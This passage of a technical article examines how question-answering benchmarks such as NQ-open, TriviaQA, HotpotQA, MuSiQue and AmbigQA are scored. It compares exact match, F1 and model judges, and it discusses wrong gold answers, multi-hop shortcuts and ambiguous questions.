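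| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 73.1 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 73.1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 58.8 |

Which system ranks first depends on the scorer. EMDR² ranks first under EM and F1, FiD-KD under BEM, InstructGPT without examples under the InstructGPT judge, and InstructGPT with examples under human judgment. The human result is also uncertain, since InstructGPT with examples leads EMDR² by only eight questions out of 301.

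Kamalloo and colleagues compared each scoring method's ranking of all twelve systems with the human ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.23 for EM, 0.37 for F1, 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for the InstructGPT judge.

The two InstructGPT entries account for most of EM's poor result. Without them, the correlation recalculated from the published scores is 0.66 for the other ten systems, which all give short answers. EM was thus a tolerable way to rank similar systems, though it underestimated all of them, but it failed when some systems answered in a different style.

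#### Why exact match rejected correct answers

People accepted 493 answers that EM had rejected. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause:

- About half (50.3%) had the same meaning as the gold answer. Some added or left out a word, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens", and others put the gold answer in a sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995".
- In 20.6%, the question had more correct answers than the dataset listed. One question asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, and the gold answers omit the Postal Service.
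- In 15.0%, the answer was more or less specific than the gold answer. Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" answer the question of when the 50th star was added to the American flag.
- About 14% involved an ambiguous question or a wrong gold answer.

Containment would fix the Michael Jordan example, but comparing strings can't show that the Postal Service is a government monopoly. The model judges also did poorly on such questions. InstructGPT still rejected 149 of the 493 correct answers, GPT-4 rejected 137 and BEM rejected 217. All three handled most differences in wording, but did little better than EM on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong gold answers.

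Another option is to write each gold answer as a regular expression, a pattern that matches several wordings, as in CuratedTREC, a set based on question-answering contests from the early 2000s. On 444 of its questions, scoring with the patterns put seven modern systems in the same order as human marking did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. The pattern scores were still 9.9 points too low on average. A system from 2002 beat all seven when scored with the patterns, and only human marking put InstructGPT ahead of it.

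### Separating format failure from ignorance

A low EM score can mean that a model's answers are wrong or that they are worded differently from the dataset's. In the table, adding 64 examples to InstructGPT's prompt raised its EM score by 21.3 points, but its score from human markers by only 4.4. Most of the EM gain therefore came from giving the kind of answer that EM accepts.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, a study by Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), found a larger gap. They tested eight open models on about 1,000 questions from each of the datasets HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, Quoref and DROP. The models received the passages with the questions, so a wrong answer mostly indicates a failure to use the text rather than missing knowledge.

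On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1 under EM and 84.6 when another model, Qwen 2.5 72B, judged the answers that EM had rejected. If the judge was right, 77.5 of the 92.9 points that Mixtral lost under EM were for correct answers in the wrong form, and the other 15.4 were for wrong answers. Mixtral's token F1 of 26.1 fits this explanation, because HotpotQA's gold answers average about two words, and a 13-word sentence containing a two-word gold answer has an F1 of 27.

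Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4 under EM, 49.3 points above Mixtral, but 88.7 with the judge, a lead of only 4.1 points. Gemma's EM lead comes mainly from its briefer answers, so EM alone greatly exaggerates how much better it is at answering these questions.

To check the judges, Ho and colleagues marked 1,288 answers by hand. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.22 with EM, 0.40 with F1 (counting an F1 of at least 0.5 as correct) and 0.85 with Qwen 2.5 72B, the best judge. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.3 raised the F1 correlation only to 0.45.

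The figure for EM probably exaggerates its weakness. Llama 3.1 70B had no exact matches among the hand-marked answers, although its EM scores in the main experiment were 61.0 on Quoref and 34.2 on DROP. The hand-marked sample must therefore contain a far higher share of answers that EM rejects than an ordinary sample would.

The best judge agreed least with people on job titles, where the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.90 for numbers. The figure for job titles comes from only nine questions. In one, the gold answer for the profession shared by Willi Forst and Elmer Clifton was "actor". The judge accepted "Actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer", but the human marker did not. The judge also accepted "hip hop artist" where the gold answer was professional wrestler, actor and hip hop musician. People can reasonably disagree about such cases, so the instructions to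 a judge should state how to treat incomplete answers and extra claims.

### How far to trust a model judge

#### Long answers with invented details

Model judges can also accept plausible falsehoods. In the NQ-open study, people rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave when prompted without examples. Kamalloo and colleagues found content that no source supported in 47 of these. One answer described in detail how Jack Nicholson won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, but he won it in 1976. Acting as judge, InstructGPT accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9.

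Much of this doesn't show in the overall score. The InstructGPT judge gave these answers 77.1%, only 5.7 points above the human verdict, because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It accepted 232 answers, while people accepted 215. Since at least 30 of its 232 were wrong, it must also have rejected at least 13 that were right. It therefore misjudged at least 43 answers, though the totals differ by only 17.

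The judge's errors also favoured the style of answer InstructGPT gave without examples in its prompt. The judge scored these answers 9.3 points higher than those given with examples, whereas people scored them 4.4 points lower. An automatic judge can therefore reverse a comparison even between two ways of prompting the same model.

#### Access to the gold answer

These judges were weak by current standards, and GPT-4's gain over InstructGPT shows how much a better model can help. Giving the judge the reference answer also helps. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 grade solutions to mathematics problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true result and 0 is chance agreement, it scored 0.72 without the reference answer and 0.98 with it. A Qwen3 model with only 1.7 billion parameters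 scored 0.97 with the reference answer.

A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two answers, instead of producing the correct answer itself. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to compare, but Chandak and colleagues also found that, on two sets of difficult exam questions, recent judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Their study used only questions specific enough to have one identifiable answer, and many NQ-open questions are not that specific.

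A model judge may not use the gold answer it is given. In the West Bengal example, GPT-3.5 received the correct name but still accepted another politician. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have relied on information from its training instead.

#### Prompts and self-preference

Older model judges' verdicts depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. GPT-3.5's verdicts matched people's on 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers to Natural Questions. Agreement fell to 55.6% when Wang and colleagues asked it to give reasons for its verdicts, and rose to 80.4% when they asked it to reason step by step. With the original instructions, GPT-3.5 ranked Bing Chat last of five systems, although people considered Bing Chat one of the two best.

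Newer judges seem steadier. In tests by Ho and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 72B's judgments correlated with people's at between 0.85 and 0.91 across five versions of the instructions. The correlation was highest when the judge did not see the passages, perhaps because comparing two short answers rarely requires them.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that models favour their own answers by counting the cases in which a model accepted its own answer but six other judges all rejected it. These cases made up 5.8% of the answers that failed EM for Llama 3.1 8B, and less than 1% for three other models. Self-preference is therefore a minor concern when the judge has a gold answer, though a small model is a poor choice for judging its own answers.

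#### The case for string matching on TriviaQA

Jo and colleagues argue that string matching is safer than model judges on TriviaQA, whose long alias lists already cover many wordings. They had six judges mark the same answers by Qwen3-32B, which produced scores of 0.0, 3.1, 47.6, 49.4, 49.5 and 93.9. Qwen3-32B scored its own answers at 3.1, and a manual check of 100 answers showed that it kept rejecting correct ones. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the 93.9 and was biased towards accepting answers.

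Three of the six judges gave scores within two points of each other. It also seems unlikely that Qwen3-32B is so much worse at trivia than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which gave a score of 49.5. The extreme scores may come from a mismatch between the judge and its instructions, or from a program that misread the verdicts. These results are good evidence that a judge needs testing before use, but weaker evidence against judges that pass.

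Even with TriviaQA's aliases, automatic scoring is not reliable enough for every purpose. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, wanted to compare how well models estimate their own chance of being right. They found that automatic labels based on equivalence to the gold answers were "often wrong", and that the errors changed the ranking of systems, so they marked the answers to 455 TriviaQA questions by hand. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 6.4% of these questions wrong. For a model this accurate, a scorer that misjudges 5% of answers makes nearly as many mistakes as the model.

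### Why exact-match scores don't compare across datasets

A dataset with more aliases gives a model more ways to be marked right. TriviaQA averages 13.7 accepted answers per question, while Natural Questions averages 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the count.

The difference comes largely from the type of answer. Most TriviaQA answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, and alternative names for these are easy to collect automatically. Kamalloo and colleagues point out that the sources of these names rarely cover numbers or common phrases. For example, "not required in all jurisdictions", a gold answer in NQ-open, has no recorded alternatives.

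For the four systems that Wang and colleagues scored by containment, the scores were 14.5 to 17.0 points lower than those from human judges on Natural Questions, but only 7.4 to 8.1 points lower on TriviaQA. By containment, GPT-4 scored 61.8 on Natural Questions and 82.1 on TriviaQA, a difference of 20.3 points. Human judges gave it 78.8 and 90.2, a difference of 11.4 points, so almost half of the apparent difference in difficulty came from the scoring. Aliases are probably not the only reason, because the questions in Natural Questions are also more often ambiguous.

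### Wrong gold answers

A scorer that compares answers perfectly still gives the wrong result if the gold answer is false. NQ-open gives "K'iche'", a Maya people, as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, so a model that correctly answers "Mestizos" gets no credit. A model judge that follows the gold answer will make the same mistake.

Ho and colleagues selected 200 questions for hand-marking and discarded 39 (19.5%) because the gold answers were wrong. This share probably overstates the error rate of the four datasets, because the sample seems to contain an unusual number of answers that EM rejected, and wrong gold answers are one cause of such rejections.

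#### Platinum benchmarks

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised parts of fifteen existing benchmarks, including HotpotQA, so that a perfect score was possible. They call the results platinum benchmarks. They had several leading models answer each question, then inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected false gold answers, added missing alternatives and removed questions they considered badly written.

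In the three reading-comprehension sets, which included HotpotQA, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions. Most of these questions were too open-ended to list every acceptable answer. In a simpler case, a HotpotQA question asks which Mexican and American film actress Ethel Houbiers dubs into French, and the only gold answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault". The revised version also accepts "Salma Hayek", the name most people know her by.

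This method finds only some of the errors. If every model gives the same false answer as the dataset, nobody inspects the question. The revisions are also more likely to raise a model's score than to lower it, because the researchers checked only answers that had been marked wrong.

#### The ceiling on a score

Suppose that a share e of the gold answers is wrong, and that a model's true accuracy A is the same on these questions as on the rest. If wrong answers never happen to match wrong gold answers, the expected score is

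$$S = A(1 - e)$$

If a fraction e of the gold answers is wrong, a model that is always right scores 1 − e, or 95% when e is 5%. A score of 97% would then mean the model had reproduced some of the dataset's errors, perhaps because it had memorised the test or learned from the same mistaken source. Scores above 1 − e are therefore not evidence of greater accuracy.

Wrong gold answers also obscure the mistakes a model makes on correctly labelled questions. A model with a true accuracy of 98% would score 93.1% on this test, losing 5 points to errors in the dataset and only 1.9 to its own mistakes. Dataset errors don't account for all the lost points, since almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark after Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty questions, apart from the simplest arithmetic sets.

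### Auditing a sample by hand

An audit should cover both the answers that the scorer accepted and those that it rejected. Let S be the automatic score, p the share of accepted answers that a person also considers correct, and m the share of rejected answers that a person considers correct. The corrected score is

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = S\,p + (1 - S)\,m$$

Suppose a scorer gives a model 80%, and a person checks 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers chosen at random. If 96 of the accepted answers and 30 of the rejected ones are right, the corrected score is 0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.828, or 82.8%. Because the person checked only a sample, the corrected score has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. An audit of this size can reveal a badly biased scorer, but it cannot establish which of two models is more accurate when they are a point apart.

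Each model needs its own audit, because the same judge can overestimate one model's accuracy and underestimate another's, as it did with the two versions of InstructGPT. The markers should not know which model wrote an answer. They should also decide beforehand whether to judge answers against the facts or against the gold answers. Kamalloo and colleagues judged against the facts, while Wang and colleagues kept some gold answers with factual errors and treated them as correct. Judging against the gold answers tests how well the scorer matches answers, but it measures the model's factual accuracy less reliably.

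Human marking is also uncertain. The first two markers in the NQ-open study disagreed on 13.6% of answers, mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or had an answer that changes over time. Wang and colleagues reported agreement between markers above 95% on Natural Questions, but they had first removed 16% of the questions, including those with answers that change over time.

An audit can also improve the dataset if the markers add the correct answers they find to the gold list. But the longer list favours the audited models because it includes their wordings. A model tested later may lose points for equally good answers worded differently, so its rejected answers need the same check.

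## Multi-hop questions: what HotpotQA measures

HotpotQA's answers are as short as TriviaQA's, but its questions are multi-hop, meaning that each is meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Researchers therefore use it to test whether a model can both find and combine facts. A high score is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because many of the questions can be answered by a shortcut that needs only one of the two articles.

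### From linked paragraphs to questions

Crowd workers struggle to write a sensible question about two arbitrary paragraphs, so Yang and colleagues looked for connected pairs. They collected the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article in an October 2017 copy of English Wikipedia. When one article's first paragraph links to another article, the second article's subject often works as a bridge between two facts. To find out when Radiohead's singer was born, for example, one must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke. Links to countries often join articles with little in common, and highly technical subjects are hard to write about, so the researchers used only bridge articles from 591 hand-picked categories.

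About three quarters of the questions are bridge questions of this kind. The rest compare two similar things drawn from 42 lists, such as two basketball players. Some of these ask for a yes or no, which can make both paragraphs necessary. A reader who learns that Iron Maiden is British can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" without reading about AC/DC, but must read about both bands to answer "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?"

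The workers saw both paragraphs, wrote a question and its answer, and marked the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to reach the answer. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The paragraph on Mother Love Bone names Andrew Wood as its frontman and reports that he died days before the album's planned release. The paragraph on *Return to Olympus*, the only album by Malfunkshun, names Wood as that band's lead singer. The reader is meant to identify Wood from the first paragraph and then find his earlier band, Malfunkshun, in the second. The worker marked five supporting facts, three in the first paragraph and two in the second.

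### Two settings and a filter

In the distractor setting, a model receives ten paragraphs. Two are the gold paragraphs, which the worker used to write the question. The other eight are distractors, retrieved from Wikipedia because they share words and word pairs with the question. In the full-wiki setting, the model has to search, but only through the first paragraphs of articles, which is easier than searching whole articles.

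Yang and colleagues also tried to keep easy questions out of the test. They read a sample of questions by each of the most productive workers. If nearly all of a worker's sample could be answered from one paragraph, they moved all of that worker's questions to the training data. This moved 18,089 questions but left single-hop questions by other workers. They then ran a question-answering model on the remaining questions and moved the 60% that it answered correctly and confidently to the training data. The development and test questions all come from the remaining 40%.

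The second filter selected for difficulty, not the number of steps. In manual checks, 93.3% of the questions the model had answered were multi-hop, compared with 92.0% of the development questions. HotpotQA's "hard" questions are therefore those that a 2018 model failed, so the label is weak evidence of how hard they are for a current model.

### Scoring the evidence as well as the answer

HotpotQA's official scorer marks the answer with EM and token F1, and then marks the evidence. A model lists the sentences it considers supporting facts, and the scorer calculates precision and recall by comparing this list with the gold list. Joint precision and joint recall are products of the figures for the answer and the evidence:

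$$P_{\text{joint}} = P_{\text{ans}}P_{\text{sup}}, \qquad R_{\text{joint}} = R_{\text{ans}}R_{\text{sup}}, \qquad \text{Joint } F_1 = \frac{2P_{\text{joint}}R_{\text{joint}}}{P_{\text{joint}} + R_{\text{joint}}}$$

Suppose a model answers "Malfunkshun band" and lists four of the five supporting facts and no other sentence. The answer has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and the evidence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8. Joint precision is then 0.5, joint recall is 0.8, and

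$$\text{Joint } F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.62$$

Joint EM is 0 because it requires both the exact answer and the exact set of sentences. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes joint F1 as the product of the two F1 scores, which would give 0.59 here. Scores calculated this way are not quite comparable with the official results.

Requiring models to identify the supporting evidence lowers scores sharply. On the development questions in the distractor setting, the baseline model built by Yang and colleagues had an EM of 44.4 for the answer alone but a joint EM of 11.6. Its joint EM in the full-wiki setting was 2.5. However, people also disagree about which sentences are necessary. When Yang and colleagues scored crowd workers against each other, the answers had an F1 of 91.4, but joint EM was 52.3. Joint F1, which penalizes small differences in the evidence much less,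 was 82.6.

A good joint F1 doesn't guarantee useful evidence. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, describe a model that answered correctly but gave one supporting fact and one irrelevant sentence as evidence, leaving out the sentence that contained the answer. The joint F1 was still 0.5. One published model took its answer from outside the evidence it listed on 11.6% of questions. A version restricted to its listed evidence reduced this to 1.5%, but its joint F1 was slightly lower (50.7 compared with 52.5).

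The evidence scores have faults, but they are the only part of HotpotQA's official scoring that checks more than the final answer, and many recent papers leave them out. Brehme, Hillebrand and colleagues note in *MH-RAG-DIVE* (2026) that multi-hop evaluations typically focus on the final answer. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), for example, Liu compares ten ways of prompting a search agent and reports only answer EM in the main results table. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) is an exception and reports answer, evidence and joint scores.

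The omission can hide a drop in evidence scores. In *Compiled Memory*, an early version of a method that revises an agent's instructions improved answer F1 but lowered supporting-fact F1. Evidence scores can also help explain a gain. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026), a new method raised GPT-4.1 Mini's answer EM on HotpotQA from 34.5 to 58.8, but its supporting-fact F1 only from 65.5 to 68.7. Better evidence therefore probably explains little of the improvement, which may come from better inference or from answers closer to the expected wording.

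### Does a right answer take two steps?

Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% of a sample of 100 development and test questions needed only one of the two paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) challenged this estimate with a model that could not combine paragraphs. The model, based on the early language model BERT, read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it produced an answer and estimated whether the paragraph contained one, then returned the answer from the most promising paragraph. It reached an F1 of 67.1 in the distractor setting, less than three points below the best system on the leaderboard at the time.

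People also scored almost as well without one of the gold paragraphs. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 bridge questions, each with the eight distractors and only the gold paragraph that contained the answer. These students had an F1 of 82.1, compared with 87.4 for students who saw all ten paragraphs.

These results are compatible with the 6% figure because the two groups counted different things. Yang and colleagues seem to have asked whether both paragraphs are necessary to establish everything the question states. Min and colleagues asked whether a reader can pick out the right answer from the paragraphs supplied, even without confirming every detail. They sorted 100 bridge questions on this basis:

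| Type of bridge question | Share | Example | Why one paragraph is or isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor? | The paragraphs mention several universities |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? | Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position |
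| Redundant facts | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? | The company had only one founder, so the shipbuilding clue is unnecessary |
| Single-step question | 8% | When did Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" come out? | One sentence contains everything |

The remaining 4% had wrong or ambiguous gold answers. The 8% share of single-step questions is close to the original estimate of 6%, so the disagreement is mainly about the 61% with weak distractors or redundant facts.

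The question about Malfunkshun has a redundant fact too. The paragraph on *Return to Olympus* states that the band's lead singer later joined Mother Love Bone and then died, which is enough to answer the question without knowing anything about "Apple".

Weak distractors let a model choose an answer by its type. If a question asks for the former name of an animal and only one paragraph is about an animal, the model needn't work out which animal the question means. When Min and colleagues cut each question down to five words, beginning with the question word, their model's F1 fell only from 67.1 to 52.1.

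Better distractors helped only partly. Min and colleagues chose new ones that their model mistook for the source of the answer, and its F1 fell to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after retraining on similar distractors. Searching all of Wikipedia makes choosing by type harder, and the model's F1 in the full-wiki setting was only 38.4, but failed searches caused much of that drop. With 500 retrieved paragraphs it scored 39.1, and adding the two gold paragraphs raised this to 53.1. A low full-wiki score may thus reflect poor retrieval more than a need for two-step reasoning.

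Comparison questions have fewer shortcuts. The single-paragraph model did little better than chance on most of them, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" But these questions usually offer only two answers, so a guess is right about half the time. Separate scores for bridge and comparison questions are therefore more informative than one average.

#### What a model could do and what it does

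One model's success with a shortcut doesn't prove that other models use it, so *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) introduces a test that works on any model. For a question with two supporting facts, the test runs the model twice, each time with a different fact removed, and keeps the answer in which the model is more confident. If that answer is right, the model could have answered the question without connecting the two facts. The paper calls this disconnected reasoning.

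XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points required connecting facts. A much simpler model scored roughly as many points by connecting facts, so most of XLNet's improvement over it came from disconnected reasoning, or answering without connecting the facts. XLNet's other 54.4 points are an upper limit on what it gained from shortcuts, because a model that can answer without a fact may still use that fact when it is available.

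The same test works on evidence scores. A model can find each supporting fact separately, because each resembles part of the question, and list both without connecting them.

### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

The same researchers then built *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), a dataset designed to limit shortcuts. They took existing single-hop questions, including some from SQuAD and Natural Questions, and joined them into chains of two to four steps. Two questions can form a chain if the answer to the first appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

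Shortcuts are more likely to raise a model's score when a question requires more steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes four steps correctly only 66% of the time. If it can guess the final answer without the earlier steps 70% of the time, it scores higher by skipping them.

To prevent this, Trivedi and colleagues tested both parts of each pair with trained models. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two questions, a₁ and a₂ their answers, C a set of paragraphs and M the model. They kept the pair only if

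$$M(q_2 \text{ with } a_1 \text{ masked},\ C) \neq a_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad M(q_1,\ \text{no paragraphs}) \neq a_1$$

For the Namibian example, the model is given "Who succeeded ___?" with ten paragraphs, one of which contains the answer. If it can name Pohamba, the first step is unnecessary and the filter drops the pair. The second condition removes first steps that the model can answer from memory. In practice, the filter allows some overlap between the model's answer and the gold answer instead of requiring the model to fail completely. The filter kept only 26.5% of the second questions.

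Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors are gold paragraphs for other single-hop questions, so they look like real evidence, which HotpotQA's distractors often don't. A model that never saw the question identified HotpotQA's gold paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6, but scored 0 on MuSiQue. Trivedi and colleagues also made sure no single-hop question, answer or gold paragraph from the training data reappeared in the test data. Without this precaution, a single-paragraph model scored 85.1 instead of 32.0.

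That score of 32.0 compares with 64.8 for the same kind of model on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, people had an answer F1 of 78.0 and the best model had 49.8. This 28-point gap was about three times the gap on HotpotQA when models were trained on the same amount of data for each.

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs every question with an unanswerable copy, whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A model gets credit only if it recognises which copy is answerable and answers it correctly. The single-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3 on this version, while the best full model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

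The filters are not perfect. When Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test on the finished development questions with newly trained models, 21% of the final steps failed it. Joining questions automatically also produces some odd questions, even though crowd workers wrote the final wording. In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) discarded seven of 80 sampled questions because the question or the gold answer was defective. One asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models they tested answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is correct, but the gold answer is "Ahmad Shah Qajar".

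### Where current models stand

Published scores from 2026 vary widely. Where the table gives two numbers, the first is for a simple prompt or standard agent and the second is for the best method in the same paper.

| Model | Source | Scorer | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max (mean) | Tao and colleagues | Model judge | 81.2 | 87.4 |
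| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a search agent | Liu | EM | 60.2; 66.1 | 51.7; 63.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* | EM | 45.0; 54.3 | 31.5; 40.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* | EM | 34.5; 58.8 | 19.5; 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *To Isolate or to Score?* (2026) | EM | – | 14.0; 30.0 |

The scorer probably accounts for much of the difference between the first row and the others. Exact match has its usual problems, and *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) notes that some gold answers in multi-hop sets also begin with a preposition that correct replies leave out. Model size matters too. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and its scores come from only 100 questions, so a MuSiQue score of 30 in a recent paper isn't evidence that leading models find the questions hard.

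Liu's MuSiQue figures are averages over chains of different lengths, weighted by the number of questions of each length. The standard agent scored 54.6 on two-step questions and 42.0 on four-step questions. The limit of 20 turns per question caused part of that drop, since the agent ran out of turns before answering 17.8% of the four-step questions. The score therefore measures search efficiency as well as reasoning.

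The three models in the first row score higher on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, although MuSiQue was designed to be harder. The samples were small and the datasets differ in the quality of their gold answers, so the six-point difference doesn't establish which dataset is harder. The scores do suggest that these models have little room left to improve on MuSiQue when they receive all the paragraphs.

#### Removing the evidence

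To check whether the three models needed the evidence, Tao and colleagues removed the supporting text for one step at a time. Accuracy fell only from 81.2% to 69.7% on HotpotQA and from 87.4% to 65.4% on MuSiQue. Removing similar amounts of irrelevant text made almost no difference. When a model had answered a question correctly with all the text, removing a supporting passage led to a wrong answer in only 16.6% of cases on HotpotQA and 27.4% on MuSiQue.

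One likely reason is that large models learned many of the facts in training. MuSiQue's filters removed questions that 2021 models could answer by a shortcut, but a current model may be able to name Sam Nujoma's successor without a supporting paragraph. The test shows that most correct answers don't depend on having every supporting passage, but it can't show how a model reached its answer when the text was complete.

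To test the models when they need the evidence, Tao and colleagues rewrote 790 MuSiQue questions with invented people, places and works. They also added false trails, such as a second manuscript by a different relative in a different museum. Removing one supporting passage now led to a wrong answer in about 94% of cases, while accuracy with the full text was still between 68.5% and 83.5%. The false trails account for part of the 94%, because a model missing a passage can follow one to a wrong answer. In a smaller test without false trails, invented names and rewritten evidence raised the share of wrong answers after a passage was removed from 23.3% to 57.9%.

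These models can therefore combine facts when a question can't be answered any other way, though their ordinary HotpotQA and MuSiQue scores don't prove it. The rewritten questions also show wider gaps between models. GPT-4o fell from 71.2% on a sample of 73 MuSiQue questions to 16.4% on the rewritten versions, while Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 93.2% to 89.0%.

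## Ambiguous questions scored against one answer

"Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers. According to the ASQA answer that Srivastava and Memon reproduce, Charles X was king until the July Revolution forced him out on 2 August 1830, and Louis-Philippe I was sworn in on 9 August. If the only gold answer is "Louis-Philippe I", a model that answers "Charles X" gets no credit.

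A better string matcher can't fix this, because the two names belong to different people and treating them as equivalent would be a mistake. A model judge that correctly compares Charles X with the same gold answer will also reject him. It could accept him only by overriding the gold answer with its own knowledge, and a judge that does this will also accept some false answers. This helps explain why the model judges Kamalloo and colleagues tested did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions.

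### Where the second answer comes from

AmbigQA is a dataset of NQ-open questions with every plausible answer. Min and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 of its development questions by the source of the ambiguity. The shares for each source add up to more than 100% because some questions are ambiguous in several ways.

| Source | Share | Question | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 39% | In which season of *Grey's Anatomy* do Meredith and Derek marry? | Informally in season 5, legally in season 7 |
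| Property | 27% | How many episodes are in season 2 of *Seven Deadly Sins*? | 25, or 26 with a bonus episode |
| Entity | 23% | How many sacks did the American football player Clay Matthews make? | 69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III |
| Answer type | 16% | Who sings "What a Beautiful Name"? | The group Hillsong Live, or its lead singer Brooke Ligertwood |
| Time of asking | 13% | When does the new *Family Guy* season come out? | 1 October 2017 for season 16, 25 September 2016 for season 15 |
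| Several questions in one | 3% | Who were the British prime minister and viceroy during the Quit India movement? | Winston Churchill and Victor Hope |

The question about France also involves time, but resolving its ambiguity would require a narrower date in the question itself. Knowing when someone asked it would not help.

Differences in granularity are easier to handle. "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" are both true answers to a question about where the Citrus Bowl takes place. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, therefore call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. By this definition, "Where is the oldest bristlecone pine tree located?" is unambiguous, although AmbigQA lists it as ambiguous because its answers include a peak, a state and a country.

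### How AmbigQA's annotators searched for readings

Many ambiguities become apparent only when someone looks for the answer. For example, the question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has two answers on Wikipedia, 4 November 2001 for the London premiere and 16 November for the general release. Min and colleagues therefore gave crowd workers a search box limited to English Wikipedia and asked them to find every plausible answer to each question. Workers who found several answers rewrote the question for each one, changing as little as possible. Each rewrite and its answer form a disambiguation. For questions whose answers depend on when they are asked, the workers covered up to three of the most recent events before 1 January 2018.

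Two workers independently annotated each development and test question. If their answers did not match exactly, a third worker reviewed both lists and could correct or combine them. Only one worker annotated each training question, and nobody reviewed the answers.

The first two workers' lists had an F1 of 60.8 when scored against each other. In 24% of cases, the reviewer had to make changes because one worker had missed a reading or included an invalid one. On a sample of 50 reviewed questions, the researchers' own answers had an F1 of 89.0 against the workers'. People seem to agree fairly well on which readings are valid, but a single annotator easily misses some.

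#### Scoring answers and rewrites

Suppose a model returns m pairs, each made up of a rewritten question xᵢ and an answer yᵢ. The annotators recorded n pairs, each with a question x̄ⱼ and a set Ȳⱼ of accepted wordings for its answer. Each of the model's pairs receives the score

$$c_i = \max_{1 \le j \le n} \mathbb{I}[y_i \in \bar{Y}_j]\, f(x_i, \bar{x}_j)$$

The term 𝕀 is 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise, and f measures how similar the two rewritten questions are, from 0 to 1. Precision is the sum of these scores divided by m, recall is the sum divided by n, and F1 is again their harmonic mean.

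Min and colleagues use three versions of f:

- **F1 on answers** sets f to 1 and so ignores the rewrites. A model that names only one of the two French kings has an F1 of 0.67.
- **F1 with BLEU** uses BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences from machine translation. Copying the original question scores well, since the correct rewrites change only a few words.
- **F1 with EDIT-F1** compares only the words that each rewrite adds or deletes. If the reference changes "Who made the play The Crucible?" to "Who wrote …" and the model adds "in 2012" instead, the pair scores 0.

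The best system in the 2020 study scored 35.9 for answers on the test set but only 6.3 on EDIT-F1, partly because EDIT-F1 can undervalue a good rewrite of a question when it uses different words.

### Are over half of the questions really ambiguous?

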